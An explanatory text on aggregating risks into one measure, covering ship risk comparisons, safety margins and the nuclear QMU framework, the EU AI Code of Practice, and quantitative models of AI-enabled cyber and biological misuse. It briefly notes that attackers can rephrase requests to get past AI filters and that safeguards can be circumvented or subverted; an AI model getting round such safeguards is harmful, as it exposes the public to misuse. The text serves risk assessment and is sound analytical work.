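- Type 1 combines independent risks of the same kind, such as several risks to the crew's safety.
- Type 2 combines independent risks of different kinds, such as safety and environmental risks.
- Type 3 combines risks that affect one another.

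They illustrated all three with invented risks. These were the ten for each ship:

| Risk | Crewed ship | Uncrewed ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1, environmental | major, remote | major, remote |
| 2, environmental | major, improbable | critical, improbable |
| 3, environmental | critical, highly improbable | critical, highly improbable |
| 4, safety | disastrous, incredible | negligible, incredible |
| 5, safety | critical, highly improbable | negligible, incredible |
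| 6, safety | marginal, remote | negligible, remote |
| 7, safety | critical, improbable | negligible, improbable |
| 8, operational | major, incredible | major, incredible |
| 9, operational | marginal, improbable | major, improbable |
| 10, operational | negligible, improbable | critical, improbable |

For safety risks, "critical" means 1 to 10 deaths and "disastrous" means 10 to 100. The team counted injuries as fractions of a death, using equivalents from IMO, so "major" means 0.1 to 1 deaths, "marginal" 0.01 to 0.1, and "negligible" 0.001 to 0.01. Their totals imply that "remote" means a frequency of at most 1 in 1,000, and that each less likely level is a tenth of the one before, down to 1 in a million for "incredible".

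The type 1 comparison covered only the four safety risks, and the uncrewed ship was clearly safer. The crewed ship's risk integral was between 0.000014 and 0.0034, while the uncrewed ship's was at most 0.0000016. The lowest figure for the crewed ship was therefore more than eight times the highest for the uncrewed one. Small mismatches between the paper's inputs and these totals don't change which ship ranks as safer.

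For type 2, the team needed a common scale for all three kinds of harm. They treated 1 to 10 deaths as equivalent to a restriction on the ship's operation for environmental reasons, and also to the ship's withdrawal for repairs in a naval base. More than 100 deaths were equivalent to the loss of the ship. This is the calculation in which the uncrewed ship came out worse. Splitting the upper end of each total by kind of harm shows why:

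| Kind of harm | Crewed ship (thousandths) | Uncrewed ship (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 1.35 | 3.76 |
| Safety | 3.43 | 0.002 |
| Operational | 0.005 | 2.61 |
| Total | 4.79 | 6.38 |

Hardly any of the uncrewed ship's total comes from danger to people. About two fifths comes from operational problems, mostly the chance of needing repairs in a naval base, which the team counted as equal to the deaths of up to ten people. If operational harm counted for less than about 39% of its assigned value, the crewed ship would have the higher total. The exponent matters much less, since the uncrewed ship would still have the higher total with a = 1. The paper prints the lower end of the uncrewed ship's range as 2.539 × 10⁻⁹, but the inputs give 2.539 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the crewed ship's 1.907 × 10⁻⁵.

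Barker and colleagues call any aggregated risk "fragile to the weighting scheme" and say that a single total may hide which kind of risk contributes most to it. They advise assessors to record the equivalents as assumptions and test how much changing them alters the result. They consider the choice of equivalents a policy decision that individual assessors should not make.

Type 3 accounts for one risk changing the likelihood or consequence of another. The paper's cautionary example is the Gaussian copula, a formula banks used to combine the chances that different borrowers would default. It represented the dependence between borrowers with one parameter and missed many of the real connections, which contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Such formulas also need exact probabilities, which the ship assessments didn't have, so the team adjusted the ratings by judgement.

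For the crewed ship, they assumed that risk 5 made risk 4 more likely, so they moved risk 4 from "incredible" to "improbable", which multiplied its frequency by 100. For the uncrewed ship, they raised one consequence from "critical" to "disastrous". The upper totals became 0.028 for the crewed ship and 0.0068 for the uncrewed one, so the crewed ship was now worse. But these totals match an exponent of 1.2, while the earlier ones used 1.4. With 1.4 throughout, the totals would be 0.067 and 0.012, and the crewed ship would still be worse.

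The adjustment to risk 4 is a bigger problem, because it accounts for over 90% of the crewed ship's new total. Risk 5 is "highly improbable", with a frequency of at most 1 in 100,000, and it can't trigger accidents more often than it happens. It could therefore raise the frequency of risk 4 from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in 100,000 at most, far below the 1 in 10,000 that the team used. With that limit, the crewed ship's upper total would be about 0.011, slightly below the uncrewed ship's 0.012. The case for either ship therefore depends on a few assumptions that are not visible in the final totals.

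### "Globally at least equivalent"

A common scale also allows the risk from one hazard to be higher in a new system if the risk from others is lower by at least as much. French railway engineers call this principle *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent", where "globally" means "taken as a whole". The new system's total risk must be no higher than that of a comparable existing one.

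RSSB describes a similar trade-off in bad weather. Slowing trains makes a derailment less likely, but it also causes delays and cancellations. Stations become crowded and passengers get frustrated, which leads to more accidents and assaults on staff. RSSB's interactive model adds up these effects to show whether a given speed limit reduces the total risk. In some combinations of weather and speed, the limit may not reduce it.

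Whether a speed limit reduces total harm depends on the weather and on how injuries are weighted against deaths. Suppose a limit prevents 0.1 deaths a year from derailments, but the crowding it causes sends three more passengers a year to hospital. If each injury counts as 1/40 of a death, the added harm is equivalent to 0.075 deaths a year, which is less than the harm prevented. If each injury counts as 1/10 of a death, the added harm is equivalent to 0.3 deaths a year, which is more. Even a limit that reduces total harm may shift risk from passengers to staff.

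A stricter principle would require the new system to be no worse on any hazard. It needs no exchange rate, but it would rule out the speed limit even if the limit prevented a hundred deaths for every extra injury.

### Do rights, trust and lives have an exchange rate?

Some people object to using one scale because they believe that certain harms cannot be expressed in a common unit. On the railway scale, a thousand cases of shock count as much as one death, and a case of shock can involve nothing worse than verbal abuse. Many would say that no number of insults adds up to a death. Rights raise a similar problem. A company that secretly recorded its passengers' conversations would wrong them even if it could show that the benefits to everyone else were larger. Trust is also hard to put on a common scale, because a company that is willing to trade its honesty for savings has already given people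 a reason not to trust it.

Philosophers call a more precise version of this objection the small-improvement argument. Suppose railway A has no cameras, while railway B films everyone but has two fewer deaths a year. A person might think that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to A, such as preventing one sprained ankle a year, should make A better. But the person may still think that neither is better, which would mean that the railways were not equal and cannot both be placed on a single scale. A critic can answer that the person is only unsure of the exchange rate, and that a sprained ankle is too small to resolve that uncertainty.

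The usual reply to the objection is that every decision implies an exchange rate, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator who requires a measure that costs $2 million per death prevented, but rejects one that costs $4 million, has in effect valued preventing a death at somewhere between $2 million and $4 million. If nobody examines these implied values, they can be very inconsistent. If one department spends $20 million to prevent one death while another turns down measures that cost $1 million per death prevented, moving the money to those measures could prevent 20 deaths instead of one.

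Valuing the prevention of a death at $8.7 million means spending $87 per person to spare each of 100,000 people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, not putting a price on a particular person. Most people already make this kind of choice when they decide whether to pay more for a safer car.

This reply is strong for small risks of death and injury, where officials make many similar decisions and can compare them. It is weaker for rights and trust. A single decision shows only that somebody preferred one option to another, not that they would accept the same exchange rate next time, or any rate. A regulator who forbids secret recording whatever the benefits is consistent, and no finite exchange rate describes that rule. The rule is harder to defend when it covers risks as well as deliberate acts, because nearly every system has some small chance of violating somebody's rights. A regulator who let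 no benefit outweigh that chance would have to forbid almost everything.

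## How are test results turned into one safety margin?

A developer who cannot estimate how many people an AI system might harm has nothing to convert into deaths or money. The developer can still ask how far each test result is from its limit. This distance is the safety margin, and there are three common ways to express it:

- absolute margin = distance from the result to the limit
- fractional margin = absolute margin / limit
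- margin over uncertainty = absolute margin / uncertainty

The absolute margin has the same unit as the test, so the example system's margins cannot be averaged as they stand. Dividing by the limit or by the uncertainty cancels the unit, which gives plain numbers for four of the five results:

| Measurement | Absolute margin | Fractional margin | Margin over uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology test | 8 points | 11.4% | 0.8 |
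| Cyber exercise | 4 steps | 25% | 2 |
| Medical errors | 3 points | 60% | 3 |
| Filter | 4 points | 4.4% | 2 |
| Expert panel | none | none | none |

The panel's rating is ordinal, so it has no margin to divide. Any single figure the developer calculates from this table therefore leaves out the panel's rating.

### Fractional margins

Fractional margins are easy to explain. In the cyber exercise, for example, the system has a quarter of its limit left. The mean of the four fractional margins is 25.2%, and the filter has the smallest, at 4.4%.

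But the developer could also report the share of harmful requests the filter misses, which is 6% against a limit of 10%. The distance is still 4 points, but the fractional margin is now 4/10, or 40%. The mean rises to 34.1% and biology becomes the weakest result, although the system has not changed.

The other percentages have the same problem, so any of the four results can look like the weakest, depending on how the developer describes them. If the developer counts correct medical answers, the result is 98% against a limit of at least 95%, and the medical margin drops from 60% to 3.2%, the lowest of the four. If the developer instead counts wrong answers on the biology test and requests the filter missed, the biology margin becomes 26.7% and the cyber exercise is the weakest, at 25%.

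The fractional margin changes because it depends on whether zero means that a filter blocks nothing or that it misses nothing. The fractional margin works better for quantities with one natural zero, such as the load on a bridge. A bridge that can bear 300 tonnes and never carries more than 100 has a fractional margin of 67%. Engineers would more often call this a safety factor of 3. Neither number depends on how well anyone knows the bridge's load or strength.

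### Margin over uncertainty

Dividing the margin by the uncertainty solves the problem with the filter. Whether the result is reported as 94% blocked or 6% missed, the margin is 4 points and the uncertainty is 2 points, so the ratio is 2. The margin and the uncertainty are both distances, so moving the zero point changes neither.

Biology is now clearly the weakest of the four numerical results, with a ratio of 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that the plausible range extends past the limit. The range would still extend past the limit on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples, but the size of a ratio can change. The medical ratio, for example, would fall from 3 to about 2.3.

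If the developer wants a single figure, the lowest ratio is a better choice than the mean. The mean is 1.95, which looks comfortable even though one result may already be over its limit.

The developer could raise the biology ratio to 2 by changing the model so that it scores 50%, or by testing it more thoroughly until the uncertainty falls from 10 points to 4, provided that the score stays at 62%. More testing gives the developer a better reason to believe that the model is within the limit, but it doesn't make the model safer. Because the ratio depends on the developer's estimate of the uncertainty, a developer can also improve it by underestimating the uncertainty.

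### Quantification of margins and uncertainties

The best-known use of this ratio is in the American nuclear weapons programme. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so its three weapons laboratories needed another way to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. In 2001 they began using a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2006 that the agency in charge of the stockpile had endorsed QMU as its principal method for assessing warheads without nuclear tests.

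*Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) explains the idea with a petrol engine. A spark needs a minimum energy to ignite the fuel. A weaker spark produces no power, and energy above the minimum makes almost no difference to the power. The paper calls this kind of all-or-nothing step a gate, and the sudden drop in performance at the threshold a cliff. A warhead has to pass many gates, and engineers look for the margin at each one. Averaging the margins would make little sense, because a strong spark cannot make up for a blocked fuel line.

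Congress asked for an independent evaluation of QMU, which became the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). The council belongs to the National Academies, whose worked example is a detonator. It needs 100 volts to fire, and this threshold varies by up to 5 volts. The engineers design a firing system that supplies 150 volts, varying by up to 10. The calculation is:

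margin M = 150 − 100 = 50 volts

uncertainty U = 10 + 5 = 15 volts

M/U = 50/15 = 3.3

Even if the firing system supplied only 140 volts and the detonator needed 105, there would be 35 volts to spare.

Adding the two uncertainties assumes that the weakest supply is paired with the most demanding detonator. If the two uncertainties vary independently, engineers usually take the square root of the sum of their squares, as Eardley and colleagues describe. The total uncertainty is then about 11.2 volts, and the ratio rises to 4.5 for the same equipment. A reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell which method the engineers used.

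How large the ratio should be depends partly on the use. Eardley and colleagues point out that a helicopter engine has to be much more reliable than a car engine. It also depends on what U stands for. To be about 99.87% sure of passing a gate, an engineer would need these ratios:

| Meaning of U | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| The largest possible error | just over 1 |
| Two standard deviations of a normal distribution | 1.5 |
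| One standard deviation of a normal distribution | 3 |
| Half-width of a Lorentzian distribution | about 236 |

A Lorentzian distribution has a similar hump to a normal one, but extreme values are far more common. Eardley and colleagues compare such extremes to the everyday chance that something is "broken". They also note that there are too few data on the nuclear parts of a warhead to establish the shape of the distribution. (Their own formula subtracts U from the margin before dividing, so their ratios are lower by 1.)

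The biology ratio of 0.8 is just as ambiguous. If errors follow a normal distribution and the 10 points are one standard deviation, there is a 21% chance that the true score is over the limit. If they are two standard deviations, the chance is about 5%. The National Academies describe M/U as a measure of confidence, while Eardley and colleagues insist that confidence is not a number like M/U. They are right if confidence means a probability, because M/U can be converted into a probability only after someone specifies the distribution.

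The detonator's threshold is a physical fact, but somebody chose the AI model's 70% limit on the biology test, perhaps from an estimate of expected harm and perhaps by judgement. A model that scores 71% is barely more dangerous than one that scores 69%. A high ratio therefore gives good reason to think that a model is within its limit, but no reason to think that the limit is in the right place.

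### What the review found

*Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and encouraged the laboratories to use it more. QMU had led them to take uncertainty more seriously, where they had previously concentrated on margins. According to the chapter, the ratio is most effective for following one weapon over time. For example, engineers can calculate it as the gas in a warhead's gas bottle ages, and replace the bottle before the ratio gets too low. An AI developer could follow successive versions of a model in the same way, as long as the test and the method for estimating uncertainty stayed the same. Comparing different systems is riskier, and Eardley and colleagues urged caution in comparing one weapon with another.

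The committee also concluded that an assessor needs more information than one or a few ratios can provide. The laboratories had not yet identified all the gates, and a narrow pass at one gate can change what the next one requires. The example system's filter and biology score are similarly connected, and separate ratios don't show that connection.

The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that the 2007 assessment explicitly applied QMU to only one measure for each warhead. This was the energy released by the first stage of the explosion, compared with the minimum needed to make the second stage work. A representative of Sandia, one of the three laboratories, described the assessment as "one percent QMU-ized". Still, the analysis of one warhead, the W88, had prompted two design changes that Los Alamos expected to increase its margin. The National Academies recommended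 that the laboratories report the margin and uncertainty for every critical gate.

Eardley and colleagues warn, however, that a change made to increase a margin may also add uncertainty. Suppose the developer of the example system retrains the model to remove some of its knowledge of biology, and its score falls to 57%. The margin grows from 8 points to 13. But if the developer is now less sure that the test can bring out the knowledge that remains, and the uncertainty grows from 10 points to 17, the ratio of margin to uncertainty falls slightly, from 0.8 to 0.76.

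### How the uncertainty can be too small

The laboratories estimated much of their uncertainty by running a computer simulation many times with slightly different inputs and seeing how much the results varied. The committee thought this method was too narrow because it shows how sensitive the simulation is to its inputs, but not how wrong the simulation itself may be. Some physical processes were missing from the models or modeled only crudely, and even the best supercomputers could not solve the equations with full precision. The laboratories did not estimate these numerical errors separately.

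The models also had four adjustable settings, which the laboratories called knobs, that represented physics the laboratories did not understand well. The laboratories set the knobs to match past tests, so a good match with those tests did not guarantee a good prediction for a changed warhead, especially as the United States had rarely tested weapons close to their thresholds. The range of results also depended on which inputs were varied, and the committee thought that varying more of them would almost certainly widen it.

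An AI developer can make the same mistake with a filter. Suppose the developer tries 560 harmful requests and the filter stops 94% of them. The uncertainty is about 2 points at two standard deviations, if it covers only chance in which requests were sampled. With 56,000 requests, it would shrink to 0.2 points, and the ratio would rise from 2 to 20. But if all the requests were in plain English, the developer still wouldn't know how well the filter stops requests in code or in another language. If an attacker found a phrasing that got through half the time, the filter would be far below its limit, however high the ratio.

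It also matters whether the uncertainty comes from differences between devices or from ignorance that applies to all of them. The committee imagined two designs, each with a 90% chance of success. In the first, a random 10% of the devices fail. In the second, the devices are practically identical, and the engineers are 90% sure that they all work. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99% for the first design, but leaves it at 90% for the second, because if one fails, so does the other. Copies of an AI model are like the second design. If the testers have underestimated how much biology the model has learned, they have underestimated it for every copy.

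Past predictions offer an outside check on the safety margin. Eardley and colleagues suggested counting how often nuclear tests had surprised the experts who planned them. They guessed from informal conversations that there had been about 24 surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2%, and proposed that a historian establish the true number. They contrasted such a record with NASA's former claim that the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash was one in 100,000. The actual rate was between 1% and 2%, at least a thousand times higher. Such a record captures mistakes that nobody thought to include in U, but is less informative if new systems differ greatly from old ones.

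### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union now expects AI developers to allow for uncertainty in a similar way. In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that may pose systemic risks. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), these are currently models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI, according to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

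Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer normally sets measurable tiers for each risk, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and may proceed only if it is. The margin has to be appropriate for the risk and take account of three things:

- the sources of the risk, which may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment
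- the assessment itself, which may be wrong, for example because testers did not bring out the model's full ability (under-elicitation) or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, which someone might get around, switch off or subvert

The uncertainty in a QMU ratio can leave out under-elicitation and later improvement, which differ from ordinary measurement error because both make the measured score too low. Suppose that better prompting would add 5 points to the example system's biology score of 62%, and that new tools will add another 4 within a year. The developer should then compare 71% with the limit, which gives a margin of −1 point even before allowing for random error. Including these 9 points in the uncertainty would treat them as if they were as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

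The Code sets no minimum margin and gives no formula for calculating one. It lets developers express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and a margin between two such words, like the expert panel's margin, has no numerical size. Developers must determine whether each risk and the "overall systemic risk" are acceptable, but the Code leaves them to explain how they reach the overall judgement. A company could report its lowest ratio, give a qualitative verdict, or use another method it can justify.

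This flexibility is partly justified, because a margin that suits a medical error rate may be far too small for a biological weapon. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends building the margin into the threshold itself. In the example system, a developer who believed that real danger began at 70% on the biology test might set the limit at 55%. This is simple to apply, but outsiders can't check whether the 15 points are enough unless the developer publishes both numbers and the reasons for the gap.

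It is unclear whether any developer has published its safety margin as a number. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used the Code to write an example framework for a hypothetical developer. That framework calls for "appropriate safety margins" in the developer's decisions. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) outlines quantitative thresholds, and its 2026 edition cites the Code's safety chapter. A threshold, such as a limit of 5%, is only one of the three numbers needed for the ratio, along with the measured result and its uncertainty. According to AI Frontiers, companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports. The EU's AI Office receives the full framework, so a company could give regulators a numerical margin without publishing it.

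## How are tests, trials and expert judgement combined into one risk estimate?

A safety margin doesn't show how much harm a system might do. To estimate the harm, an assessor can describe step by step how the system could cause it, and use each test result as evidence about one of the steps. Nobody then has to average a biology score with an error rate, because each result helps to estimate a different quantity. The assessor multiplies these quantities to get the expected harm, which is the average harm per year:

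expected harm = attacks per year × probability that an attack succeeds × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 200 attacks a year on a certain type of company. Without AI, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 8%, the expected harm is $32 million, so AI adds $12 million a year.

AI might also let the criminals make 300 attacks instead of 200. That change alone would add $10 million, but both changes together would add $28 million, $6 million more than the sum of their separate effects. A weighted sum of test scores would leave out this interaction.

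### The six steps

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, set out a six-step method for building such estimates in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack.

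The first step is to choose scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack, such as a criminal gang using ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against a small company. The team's lists allowed 560 combinations. The team favoured attacks that had been common and dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists sabotaging a power station.

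Next, they build a risk model for each scenario from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They divide the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does, so they multiply the probabilities of each stage succeeding given success in the earlier ones. If those probabilities are 60%, 50% and 80%, then 24% of attacks succeed. If attackers can try two independent routes through one stage, with probabilities of success a and b, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Routes with a 30% and a 40% chance give 58%.

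The third step is to estimate all four quantities for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. The team tested whether a reviewer would notice mistakes by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one person and three errors.

The fourth step is to choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI systems, as an indicator for each quantity. The cyber models use Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. The researchers ranked the Cybench puzzles by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them. For BountyBench, a language model ranked the tasks in four ways, and the researchers combined the rankings by adding up each task's positions. With this method, the order of two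 tasks can depend on which other tasks are in the set.

In the fifth step, experts estimate how much AI would change each quantity. They assume that a particular task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably do, and that attackers have full access to the system. They then give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. After discussing the estimates as a group, they revise them privately and don't have to agree. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered only the probability that a criminal group develops and deploys malware. Its experts used the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and the researchers combined the estimates mathematically.

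The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert considers plausible, and calculates the total. Thousands of these totals show the average risk and how uncertain it is.

Multiplying everybody's best guesses would be simpler, but it can give the wrong average. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this average:

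average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

If the damage from an attack is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $9 million, the average is $3 million.

### From a test score to a probability

The fifth step has a large effect on the result. In the invented example, suppose the experts agree that AI would help the criminals but think the new success rate could be between 6% and 15%. AI would then add between $4 million and $40 million a year. If the success rate were known to be 8% but the number of attacks could be between 150 and 250, AI would add between $9 million and $15 million a year.

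Running the benchmark more often would not narrow the first range. A thousand runs could establish that the AI completes a task 92% of the time, but someone would still have to judge what this means for an attack on a real company.

The example system's developer would face the same difficulty. The system completes 12 steps of the cyber exercise, but this does not directly give the probability that a real attack would succeed. The filter misses 6% of harmful requests, but a risk model needs the probability that an attacker gets at least one request through, and an attacker can rephrase a request and try again. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one past the filter.

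Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that attackers always get full access, since determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. They suggest adding a probability of access to the formula as safeguards improve.

### The nine cyber models

The nine scenarios cover five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The team estimated the yearly damage from each attack without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could do the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. These were the results for the AI of October 2025:

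| Attacker | Attack | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (amateurs) | phishing | the largest increase |
| Level 2 | theft of data | increase |
| Level 2 | theft and sale of passwords | increase |
| Level 3 | flooding a website with traffic | increase |
| Level 3 | ransomware, small company | increase |
| Level 3 | ransomware, large company | decrease |
| Level 4 | sabotage of a small facility | increase |
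| Level 4 | sabotage of a large facility | increase |
| Level 5 (leading states) | espionage | decrease |

The increases in seven of the nine scenarios are less striking than they look, because the team only included scenarios where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The models are more informative about how AI helps. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

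Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. The team approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. In each of two rounds, each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cyber security experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

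The two decreases may come partly from the shape of the language model's ranges. Its output did include arguments that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which can lower the average even when the best guess goes up. Suppose the most likely damage without AI is $2 million, with the earlier range of $1 million to $9 million. If the language model's estimate raises the most likely value to $2.2 million but has a range of $1.5 million to $3 million, the average falls from $3 million to about $2.2 million.

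### How far the experts agree

An expert whose estimates are far from everyone else's has a reason to be less certain and give a wider range. Murray and colleagues checked whether the nine experts did this, using a correlation that would be 1 if an expert's ranges always widened with distance from the group and 0 if there were no relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. One expert apparently overlooked the estimate without AI and gave a value three times lower.

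The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the method's results were least certain for the most capable AI.

The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away. But its quantities were up to 70% lower, and because the quantities are multiplied together, two that are each 70% lower make the total 91% lower, an elevenfold difference. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's. Eight scenarios depend on the language model, so their totals may be far too low.

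None of this measures calibration, which is whether the truth falls within an expert's ranges as often as the expert expects. If an expert is 80% confident in each of a hundred ranges, about 80 of them should contain the truth. Nobody can check this here because nobody has measured the true effect of AI on these attacks. Agreement among the experts would not show that they are well calibrated, since they could all be wrong in the same direction.

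Murray and colleagues largely accept these criticisms. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but defend publishing them because experts can then see precisely where they disagree, which a word like "significant" would hide. They also propose comparing their predictions with evidence. They could publish predictions before an uplift trial, which compares people who have AI help with people who don't. One of their models predicts that ransomware attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI can do all of BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. It may be hard to prove that AI caused such a rise, because criminals' methods are changing at the same time as AI. But the absence of a rise would be strong evidence against the model.

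### What the models leave out

The choice of scenarios favours familiar attacks. Experts told Murray and colleagues that AI might lead to entirely new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. The team replied that new attacks would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. This is reasonable for a short forecast, but less so for a decision to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a developer can't withdraw them. New attacks are also hard to fit into the method, because an attack that has never happened has a starting frequency of zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero.

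The estimate can also miss very large losses, because the experts' ranges express uncertainty about the average damage, not how much damage varies between attacks. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $20 billion loss adds $20 million to the expected yearly harm, as much as all the ordinary attacks caused before AI in the invented example. Experts could easily overlook this when estimating an average, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such losses separately.

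The cyber models also leave out any improvement in defences, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. They don't include the extra attackers that a higher success rate might attract. They count only economic damage, so all nine results are in dollars, but a cyber attack that shut down a hospital could also kill people.

A developer deciding whether to release an AI system would want to know the total risk, but the totals for the nine scenarios don't add up to it. The team had to define each scenario narrowly enough to estimate, and covering most cyber crime would take many more scenarios. The scenarios also share some sources of error. If testers failed to bring out an AI system's full ability, the benchmark results used in all nine scenarios would be too low. Murray and colleagues think this uncertainty could outweigh all the others.

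### A common unit for different developers' thresholds

Developers describe their thresholds in such different terms that outsiders can't easily compare them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to express the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in common units. They used expected harm for cyber attacks and biological weapons, but not for automated AI research:

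| Risk | Common unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | dollars of harm a year | $67.9 billion, as an illustration |
| Biological weapons | expected casualties | no figure yet |
| Automated AI research | speed of AI progress | limit of five times the trend for three months |

For cyber attacks, they started from an estimate that cyber crime does $500 billion of harm a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided it among ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a further 10% because of AI, and $4 million of harm per success. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, so they assumed that 60% of the extra attacks would succeed:

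50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The ten types together came to $67.9 billion for a model of this ability that anyone could use through a public service.

The 60% treats success in a simulation as success against real companies. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the probability by multiplying the estimated chances of success at each stage, which they took from the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues:

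0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

With 8.4% instead of 60%, the $12 billion falls to $1.7 billion. Both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, and Anterola and colleagues describe the sevenfold gap between their results as an open question.

Even so, the simulation has little effect on the total. It enters the calculation for only two types of attack, which account for $18 billion. A model that never completed the simulation would still have a total of $49.9 billion, mostly from phishing, fraud and other crimes that need little skill. The researchers chose the numbers for those crimes themselves. The calculation also covers only the extra attacks. If existing attackers used the model too, and their success rate against large companies rose from the assumed 50% to 60%, the $12 billion would become $32 billion.

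The researchers compare the total with $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law on AI. They use it only as a rough reference because the law applies it to damage from a single incident, whereas the total covers a year of mostly small crimes. To bring the total below $1 billion, a developer's safeguards would have to cut the harm to about 1.5% of its level with public access. Auditors can measure safeguards against this target, but nobody has yet shown that any developer's safeguards meet it.

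Their proposed cyber threshold doesn't use the dollar figure. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole simulation with a fixed amount of computing. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the threshold, they would require the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's completion rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%, so one lucky run would still be enough.

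### Biological weapons

The same formula works in principle for biological weapons, with harm measured in casualties. This avoids putting a money value on each life, but it also means that nobody can add the result to the cyber total. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning it to evading detection. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no observed rates of attempts or success, and experts have to estimate both for attacks that have never happened.

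The available tests and trials also cover the stages unevenly. AI systems score close to the maximum on questions about planning. On a test of practical virology, the best systems score about 52% and human experts about 22%. In Anthropic's trials, people with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anthropic judged the next version, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

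A high score on planning is weak evidence about the total risk, because the overall probability is the product of the probabilities of success at each stage. If attackers already succeed at a stage 90% of the time, perfect AI help with it can raise the overall probability by only about 11%. If they succeed 1% of the time, perfect help could raise it a hundredfold. The hardest stages are probably those that need materials or hands-on skill, and existing tests cover some of them poorly. Attackers may also have several ways through a stage. Three independent ways of getting a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of success, give a 27% chance overall, so a risk model that includes only one of them would understate the risk. Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence was too limited to give a number and listed the missing estimates instead.

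### Automated AI research

Estimating expected harm requires a path from the AI system to the harm, and automated AI research has no single path. An AI system that speeds up AI research might make cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control all more likely. This has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often it would cause harm, or how much.

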